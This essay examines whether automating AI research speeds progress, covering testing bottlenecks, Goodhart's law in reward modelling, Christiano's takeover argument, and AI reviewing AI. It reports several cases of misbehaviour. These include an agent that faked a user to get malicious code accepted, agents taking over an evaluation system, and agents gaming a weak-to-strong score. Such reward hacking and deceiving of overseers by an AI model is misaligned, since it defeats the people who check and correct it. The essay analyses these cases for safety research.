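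Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users try the products, and eventually people and organisations change how they work to take advantage of them. Each stage moves at its own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag the technology by decades in areas where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, regulators and other institutions have good reasons to be careful. Better benchmark scores are evidence of progress at the first stage, but they indicate very little about the later ones.

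On this view, automating AI research mostly speeds up invention. If a hospital takes five years to approve a new system and learn to use it, releasing the next model sooner will not cut that to one year. More capable AI could help with the approval and training, but people would still have to decide how much to trust it.

The argument is much weaker inside AI companies, which have adopted their own tools extremely quickly. Commenting on the rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, Narayanan accepts that the automation is real but denies that it implies a similar acceleration. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. He writes that these companies ship software moderately faster, but that it remains unclear how much better off their users are.

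Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would still do the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential, so they would remain a bottleneck even if AI did every specified task by itself. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will come to have similar ideas. Each researcher could then produce more while the field as a whole discovered less.

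Narayanan and Kapoor's own tests of agents on open-ended research found weaknesses in creativity and judgement. Narayanan gives these little weight because AI developers might overcome them soon, so the argument depends on the work between tasks. That argument is hard to test because nobody has a list of that work, and AI could learn to do it too. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. The framework therefore can't be used to show that recursive self-improvement won't cause a discontinuity. It does give a reason to expect a long delay between a breakthrough in an AI laboratory and its effects elsewhere.

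### Testing in other technologies

In September 2026 there was some direct evidence that testing was becoming a bottleneck in science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

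About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its work. Hall adds that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so the sample may include too many frequent users of AI.

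We would expect a growing backlog if AI helped scientists think of ideas faster than they could test them. But a backlog doesn't show that discovery has slowed, since a laboratory can run as many experiments as before while its list of ideas gets longer. The laboratory may even make more discoveries if it can pick better ideas from the longer list. The survey did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, but Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that many of them seemed worth considering, and that AI could help rank them by feasibility, novelty and expected value. Somebody would still have to weigh a cheap test of a minor idea against an expensive test of an important one.

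AI companies' own data also suggest that the gains are uneven. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks faster. By Amdahl's law, the effect depends on how much of the total time those tasks take.

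The bottleneck is much smaller in mathematics and parts of computer science, where researchers can propose an idea, work it out and check it entirely on a computer. A biologist who has predicted what a protein does still has to make it and test it in a living system. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) considers what would happen if AI became better and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer. Physical evidence, validation, trust and the choice of what to investigate would then become the main constraints.

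Medicine shows how long real-world testing can take. Suppose a drug needs 12 years to reach patients, eight of them for human trials and regulatory approval. If AI eliminated the other four years, the drug would arrive only 1.5 times as fast. New crops face a similar delay, because a field trial takes at least a growing season and one good harvest may be due more to the weather than to the seed.

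AI could still increase the number of successful drugs without shortening any trial. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI helped companies choose candidates that were twice as likely to succeed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2024 that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. In June 2026 he said he did not expect such an effect within two years, though it might come in a decade, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية*.

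Automation can speed up some of the slow steps. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes laboratories that would offer physical experiments as a service, which AI systems could order the way one program calls another. Fields that can automate their tests at acceptable risk would then accelerate sooner than the rest. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories are still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

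Some tests are slow because the outcome that matters takes a long time to appear. Doctors used to give heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, compared several of these drugs with placebos. Two of the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased the number of deaths. Doctors could measure heartbeats quickly, but to find out that the drugs were harmful they had to follow patients for months and count deaths.

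Cutting a test short can therefore speed up research while making its results less reliable. Narayanan similarly considers the people who slow down automated AI research essential to staying in control, as long as they have enough opportunities to check the work. Saving compute involves the same tradeoff. A large training run is expensive, but it also shows whether an improvement found in small models is real, so a developer that relies on smaller experiments to move faster loses part of that check.

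## The view that repeated optimisation drifts from the goal

Doctors prescribed the heart drugs because the drugs improved a measure that usually went along with survival. Some researchers expect AI development to fail in a similar way. Developers keep any dataset, training method or model behaviour that raises a score, then do the same for the next model. If a score is slightly wrong, their choices will tend to be wrong in the same direction every time. Automated research could make this worse by letting developers try many more options against the same imperfect scores.

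Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Taken literally, this is too strong, because students who revise for a mathematics exam mostly do learn some mathematics. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that the effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy measure, which makes it especially important for AI. The effect also depends on what is wrong with the measure.

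### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four could affect the researcher in the earlier example, who wanted to remove badly written web pages from a model's pretraining text.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever the measure and the goal are less than perfectly correlated. Suppose the researcher tries 1,000 versions of the filter on small models and keeps the one with the best benchmark score. That version is probably better than average, but its score is probably also partly due to luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the best player.

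In extremal Goodhart, the measure works over the usual range but fails outside it. Removing the worst pages may well improve the model. If the researcher tightens the filter until only the top 0.1% of pages remain, the model may be trained on little except encyclopedia entries and press releases, and handle ordinary writing poorly. Experiments with moderate filters might not reveal this sharp change, which is why *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones.

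Causal Goodhart happens when a measure is correlated with the goal, but improving the measure doesn't advance the goal. For example, accurate pages tend to have few spelling mistakes, because careful authors usually get both their facts and spelling right. Running a spell checker over inaccurate pages would raise their spelling scores without making them more accurate.

In the adversarial kind, a person or an AI agent manipulates the measure. If the researcher hands the filter to an agent and rewards it for the benchmark score, the agent could add the benchmark's questions and answers to the training text. Agents have exploited flaws in how they are scored, and they can find more as they become more capable. Statistical methods that correct for luck won't stop an agent that is looking for ways around them.

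### Choosing the best of a thousand

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate training methods. Their true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer can't see these values, only a score:

score = true value + error

The error is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and is independent of the true value. The developer keeps the candidate with the highest score.

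The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the scores is √(1 + s²), so the winner scores about 3.24 × √(1 + s²). On average, a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of a score comes from true value, so the winner's true value is about 3.24/√(1 + s²).

| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
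|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

With the worse measure, the developer would see twice as much progress as with the better one, but the real progress would be about half as large. The winner's score is too high because the developer picked the winner for its high score. This happens even though nobody has cheated and the error is unbiased.

A developer who knows the size of the error can correct for this. If s is 2, dividing the winning score by 5 gives the right estimate of its value, on average. *Embedded Agency* describes this as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because it only takes Bayes' rule. But if the errors of all the candidates have the same spread, dividing every score by 5 leaves the ranking unchanged, so the developer gets a better estimate of progress but still picks the same candidate.

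More candidates help only a little. With an error of 2 and a million candidates, the winner scores about 10.9 and is worth about 2.2, up from 1.4 but still less than the better measure achieved with a thousand candidates. In this case, optimising harder on a bad measure is wasteful but doesn't make the result worse. That would require a different kind of error.

### When a few errors are enormous

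Normal distributions have light tails, so extreme values, such as an error of ten standard deviations, almost never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are still rare, but much less so. Errors in timing a piece of code are plausibly heavy-tailed. The measured speed is usually wrong by a few per cent, but a program that interferes with the clock could appear to run a million times as fast as it really does.

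Suppose the true values are normal, as before, but the chance that the error exceeds any size t above 1 is 1/t². If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 10 candidates, the winner is worth about 0.8 on average. With 1,000 candidates, the winner typically scores about 40 but is worth about 0.1, hardly better than a candidate chosen at random. A good candidate has a reasonable chance of scoring highest among 10, but among 1,000 at least one almost certainly has an error larger than any plausible true value.

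El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law from a strong one. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak effect. If both the goal and the error follow power laws, and the error has the thicker tail, higher scores among the top candidates are associated with lower true values. Some candidates just inside the top group are very good, while those with the highest scores mostly owe them to error.

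These calculations assume that the error is independent of the true value, which is often unrealistic. A scorer may make bigger mistakes on better work, for instance because it is harder to judge. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and finds that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error have light tails, but that heavy-tailed errors can still make further optimisation harmful.

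### Training against a model of human preferences

The best-known experiments on this drift involve reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models into usable chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model.

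The usual formula, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, turns two scores into a probability. If the answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A lead of 1 point means that people are expected to prefer the first answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. This assumes that one number can describe how good an answer is. According to the lecture, people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and combine several qualities. They can also be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, however much data the developer collects.

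Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a language model is heavily optimised against a reward model. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for human preferences. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model against one of the proxies, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

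They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The standard measure of this distance is the KL divergence. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to give that answer than the original was, and averages this over the trained model's answers. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in the gold score fitted

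R = d(α − βd)

When they used reinforcement learning, it fitted

R = d(α − β ln d)

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a d of about 2.4.

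The αd term in the first formula matches the earlier calculation, where true value rises roughly in proportion to d when errors are normal. The −βd² term is an additional loss, which the researchers attribute mostly to extremal Goodhart. In their causal example, informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training against it produces padding. Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the peak.

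Later methods sometimes reduced the fall in quality, but the basic pattern remained. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and optimised against a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. This almost eliminated the fall when they used the combined score to choose the best of n answers, and reduced it in reinforcement learning. Some developers stopped using a separate reward model and trained directly on people's comparisons, but Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that quality still rose and then fell.

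The 2022 formulas are a poor guide to current training, though. Much reinforcement learning now relies on automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests, and Gao and colleagues did not study those. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might no longer hold for models that could.

### The limits of staying close to the original model

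A common safeguard is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the model's KL divergence from the original model. Developers hope that staying close to the original will keep the model from going badly wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the penalty can fail completely if the reward has heavy-tailed errors.

The same 1/t² error shows why. Suppose a model answers exactly as it did before 999 times out of 1,000. The other time, it gives an answer that the reward model overrates by more than a million points, which the original model would do one time in a trillion. The average reward rises by more than 1,000 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 and the model is hardly any more useful, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would produce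 a KL divergence of about 500 million, and any reasonable penalty would prevent it.

Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original. If the errors are light-tailed, the best model under the penalty becomes more useful, without limit, as developers weaken the penalty.

The reassuring half of the result depends on strong assumptions. The error must be independent of usefulness, and the original model must have some chance, however small, of giving answers of unlimited value. A bias towards long answers could violate the first assumption. The alarming half shows that useless high-scoring models exist, but not that training would find one. The errors the researchers measured in real reward models looked light-tailed. The result is therefore more useful as a warning about rewards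 developers might use in future than as an explanation of what was going wrong in 2024.

It doesn't literally apply to a test that code can only pass or fail, since the score can't be off by more than the difference between a pass and a fail. But a similar problem can arise when the model can't solve a task honestly. The only attempts with full marks will then be those that cheated or got lucky, so training will strengthen the behaviour that produced them.

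### How a flaw passes from one model to the next

The calculations so far each cover one round of selection. A developer that makes a bad choice in one round could in principle start over in the next, but developers now use AI models to help build later models, so some mistakes can carry over.

Training data is the most direct route, because models can write or select the text and practice tasks that later models learn from. A successor can pick up bad habits from this material, and they may be impossible to spot by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed suspicious numbers and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared if the two models came from different base models, so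 a developer that starts each generation from a new pretraining run may avoid this effect.

Flaws can also spread through grading. Suppose a model scores confident write-ups too highly, and a developer uses it to grade its successor's work. The successor learns to write more confidently. It may also learn to treat confidence as a sign of quality, which would make it an even worse grader of the model after it.

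A model that writes tests can leave out cases it doesn't know how to handle. A successor with the same weakness will then pass, and its high score will make people less likely to look for the problem. Chan and colleagues argue that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. If so, developers could keep getting better at selecting for ability while still selecting poorly for safety.

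Anthropic warns that misalignment, which is rare in today's models, could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors, and that people could eventually lose control of them.

Whether a flaw grows or shrinks depends on how much of it review removes. Suppose a flaw becomes 1.5 times as common in each generation without review. If review removes half of it each time, the flaw changes by a factor of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 per generation, and after ten generations it is about 6% as common as it was at the start. If review removes only a fifth, the factor is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and after ten generations the flaw is about six times as common. To shrink this flaw, review has to remove more than a third of it in every generation. For a flaw that grows by a factor g without review, it has to remove more than 1 − 1/g.

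These numbers are invented, and the growth would have to stop by the time the flaw affected all of a model's behaviour. But they show that review doesn't have to be perfect, since catching half of the flaw's instances is plenty in this example.

The calculation also assumes that review stays equally effective. Suppose review at first removes half the flaw but loses a tenth of its effectiveness every generation, perhaps because the reviewing models inherit the same blind spot. The flaw becomes less common for four generations, falling to about half its original level, and then starts to grow. By the tenth generation it is back to its original level and increasing by about 20% per generation. Someone who looked only at the first four generations would conclude that the review was working.

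The growth factor and the catch rate probably vary a lot between real flaws. A tendency to write code that crashes should be easy to remove, because the crashes are obvious. A tendency to hide mistakes from graders would be much harder to remove, because hiding the mistakes also makes the tendency difficult to detect.

### Paul Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano helped invent RLHF and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and argued that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, by which he means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be unable to stop them.

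Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that developers use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as they can. He thinks this could produce agents that pursue goals correlated with reward instead of what the developer wanted. Such an agent would behave well as long as good work was the easiest way to get a high score. If the task was too hard, or if the agent could reach the scoring system, it might do better by deceiving the people who check its work or by taking control of the scoring.

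This goes further than most of the earlier examples of Goodhart's law. A researcher can replace a badly chosen filter without interference, but an agent pursuing a high score has an incentive to prevent people from correcting the score and to hide what it has done.

Christiano argues that this has begun to happen on a small scale. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he cited an agent in a safety evaluation that created a fake user to help persuade a software maintainer to accept its malicious code. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. One likely reason is that developers penalise only the cheating they catch, so undetected cheating still earns the reward.

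Faster AI research would make this more dangerous. Christiano thinks the first six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer. Models could become much better at finding weaknesses in the measures used to assess them, and people would have less time to discover a problem before the next generation arrived.

Christiano's estimates of the risk have risen. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. In November he told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the one-year risk of a takeover was more like 10% than 1%. He thinks a takeover would be about as likely as not if companies developed AI in the fastest and easiest way possible, which he hopes they won't. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026)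 reports that he said any such number expresses a subjective opinion. The estimates show how worried he is, but they don't add evidence for the argument.

The least certain step is the one from cheating on tasks to seeking lasting control. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, shares much of Christiano's concern but lists several ways this step might not happen. An agent could take its reward and lose interest in the system it had hacked, or hold back because of the risks. In Christiano's own main example, agents took over the system running their evaluation at OpenAI but did not attempt a full takeover. By his account, they did not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

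### What could keep the drift in check

Developers can change their measures. In the earlier example, the winning candidate scored 7.2 but was worth 1.4. A retest with a fresh measurement error would give 1.4 on average, making the overestimate obvious. Developers can also repair a faulty grader or retire a benchmark that models have learned to exploit. Christiano accepts that better graders and such fixes will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Developers can fix only the faults they find, and a fresh test becomes another target for optimisation if they keep using it to choose between candidates.

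They can also use several measures at once, because different measures have different errors. Averaging two scores with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 2, would raise the winner's true value from 1.4 to about 1.9. Averaging ten such scores would raise it to about 2.7, close to what a much better single measure achieves.

The benefit is much smaller if the measures share errors. If half the variance of each measure's error is common to all the measures, even an unlimited number of them would do no better than two independent ones, and the winner would still be worth about 1.9. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models sometimes made similar errors. Combining models that differed from the start of pretraining worked better than combining models that differed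 only in their final training. A developer that has its current model write the tests, grade the answers and review the code may therefore have fewer independent checks than it appears to.

People may also notice that something is wrong while they can still fix it. Mowshowitz lists this as one way Christiano's scenario could end better, but adds that people would still have to stop once they noticed the problem. According to Infobae, Hinton said when introducing the second lecture that the risks were avoidable if people took the warning seriously.

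This works best for flaws that cause small, visible harm before they cause large harm. It also requires people to understand enough of the development process to recognise the signs. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026), Christiano predicts that people will soon find large parts of the process extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI.

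## The view that AI can strengthen checking as fast as building

Others are more hopeful than Christiano about relying on AI to review AI. A model that is better at building AI systems should also be better at finding faults in them, and a developer can run as many copies of a reviewer as of a programmer. Automation would then increase the supply of oversight along with the need for it, so the oversight gap might not grow.

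### Reasons to expect checking to keep up

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 × 97 is right takes one multiplication. Research can be similar. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the April 2026 experiment in which Anthropic's agents worked on an open safety problem. The researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them themselves.

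How much easier checking is depends on the claim. A reviewer can check the claim that a program crashes on a certain input by running it on that input. To check that the program never crashes, the reviewer has to rule out a crash on every possible input. Many safety claims are like this second kind, because they cover situations that nobody has thought of yet.

Agents also leave better records than people do. Chan and colleagues point out that reviewers can inspect an agent's logs, its written reasoning and the activity inside its network. Developers can also monitor agents continuously, which employees would not accept. An agent's log includes failed attempts, which scientists usually don't publish. Reviewers can therefore see how many attempts were made and place less trust in a result that was the best of 200.

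Like capability research, safety research involves writing code and running experiments, so AI can do both. In September 2026 OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for automating research, but said it could not assume safety would keep pace.

### AI as a reviewer of code and research

Anthropic estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. That share is more impressive given that these bugs had all reached users, so earlier checks had missed them. If a company's existing checks catch 90 of 100 bugs, a reviewer that catches a third of the other ten raises the total only to about 93, but users encounter a third fewer bugs.

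A catch rate doesn't count false alarms, though, and engineers may start ignoring a reviewer that raises too many. Anthropic also describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in their own code. But Claude now writes most of the company's code, and it may be worse at catching its own mistakes than engineers' mistakes.

AI graders agree closely with people on narrow questions. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an AI grader gave the same label as human annotators to about 97% of individual rubric items. Agreement is much lower on broader judgements, but people also disagree about those. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated reviewer of machine-learning papers reached a balanced accuracy of 69% against conference decisions, compared with 66% for people and 50% for guessing.

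Experts may not provide a clear standard for AI to match. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. When two scientists assessed the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% on how significant it was.

High agreement can also be misleading. In *EuroExec* (2026), which tested models on executives' decisions, an AI judge's scores correlated with people's scores more strongly than people's scores did with each other. This was partly because the judge exaggerated the differences between the best and worst models. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people. A developer that used agreement among AI judges to choose its rubrics could therefore wrongly conclude that its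 rubrics were improving.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

People may eventually have to train models that are more capable than they are, using judgements that are sometimes wrong. Wen and colleagues studied a small version of this problem. They had a weak model label training examples, with some mistakes, and trained a stronger model on the labels. They wanted the stronger model to use its existing knowledge instead of copying the weak model's mistakes. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

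The score was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If W is 60%, S is 75% and C is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. The PGR is negative if the strong model ends up less accurate than its teacher.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after working in parallel for five days and sharing their findings and code. Each agent cost about $22 an hour to run.

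One of the agents' unusual ideas was a method that scored 0.75. It measured how well each label fitted patterns in the strong model's internal representation of the examples, then trained the strong model only on the half that fitted best.

The comparison with people was uneven. The agents put in 800 hours, while the two people had a week, or at most 336 hours between them. The people were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit unlimited solutions to the server that calculated the PGR, so the winning score is probably too high, since it was the best of many attempts on the same test data.

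Results on other tasks are a better guide to how good the methods were. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

The researchers also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspected that their technique for finding out which replies the model preferred was too simple. But they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they worked with.

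Some agents gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, where the model had to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs to find out. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found others. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries, which is some evidence that people could still check the work, but that doesn't rule out tricks that nobody noticed.

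People chose the problem and the scoring, and also gave each agent a vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents settled on similar ideas but still nearly tripled the human score. Anthropic deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure, which most alignment problems lack. It concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

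### A follow-up with several measures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a scoring system that was harder to game. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left any one benchmark unimproved. They also hid another benchmark from the agents and required an AI monitor to approve each method's code before it ran.

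The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are much better evidence of real improvement than a high score on the benchmarks the agents were optimising.

The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people had proposed methods. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150. A later review by Claude found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

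In the test closest to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the same automated audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

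### When safety is harder to score than ability

Developers can find out whether a model has become better at coding by giving it coding tasks, but they can't safely give it a real opportunity to seize control of critical systems to see whether it would. Researchers have to use proxy measures, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply about more dangerous situations.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could make automated safety research misleading even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They are most worried about tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Later experiments expose such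 mistakes in most fields, but in alignment a developer might discover them only after deploying a dangerous model.

Individually sound studies can also lead to a badly wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each find that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and would all be wrong if it were, the chance is at least 10%. Agents can produce hundreds of papers quickly, but more papers wouldn't reduce the risk from the shared assumption.

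Automation could speed up safety research and still leave it further behind capability research. If capability research becomes four times as fast and safety research twice as fast, developers will do half as much safety research for each step in capability as before. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the difference in speedup by surveying safety and capability teams about how much AI helps them, and by comparing how quickly models improve at each type of research. In March 2026 they said it was unclear whether the productivity gains differed.

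One reply is that researchers can make more safety research measurable, as Chen and colleagues did for ten failures. Developers can also choose to put more people and compute into safety. In the example above, doubling safety research would make up the difference. But agents can't optimise against a failure that nobody has discovered. Chen and colleagues propose tools that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a full test, which would shorten the delay after someone finds it.

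Bowkis and colleagues consider two approaches to judgements that are hard to score. Developers could train agents on related tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill transfers, or they could break a difficult judgement into parts that people can assess. For instance, two AI systems could debate a claim until their disagreement comes down to a single point that a person can settle. The researchers think both approaches have serious unsolved problems, but they suggest ways to test them. One is to give non-experts AI help with questions that experts can already answer and see whether the non-experts reach the right conclusions.

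Safety research may be slower even when its results can be measured. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of methods because each training run took about 30 minutes. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would allow far fewer attempts.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Asking several models to review the same work helps much less if they share errors, as with combined reward models. With k judges and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel contains about as much information as this number of independent judges:

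k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same rate as its best member, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

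Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable interpretations. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an even higher correlation on a different task with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate at picking the better of two answers. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three judges worth about 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from different companies.

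Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Weaker models can make a panel of judges more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of much weaker open models. Adding five weak judges to six frontier judges doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But its accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the three frontier models named above did better on their own, at 93.3%. Judges whose errors are more independent don't necessarily make a better panel if they are also less accurate.

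Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes the judges share. Developers can also use checks that don't depend on a model's judgment, such as running the code or testing a method on hidden data. A reviewer that shares half of a programmer's blind spots can still catch many bugs, but its approval is not independent confirmation that the code is safe.

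### Pachocki's warning

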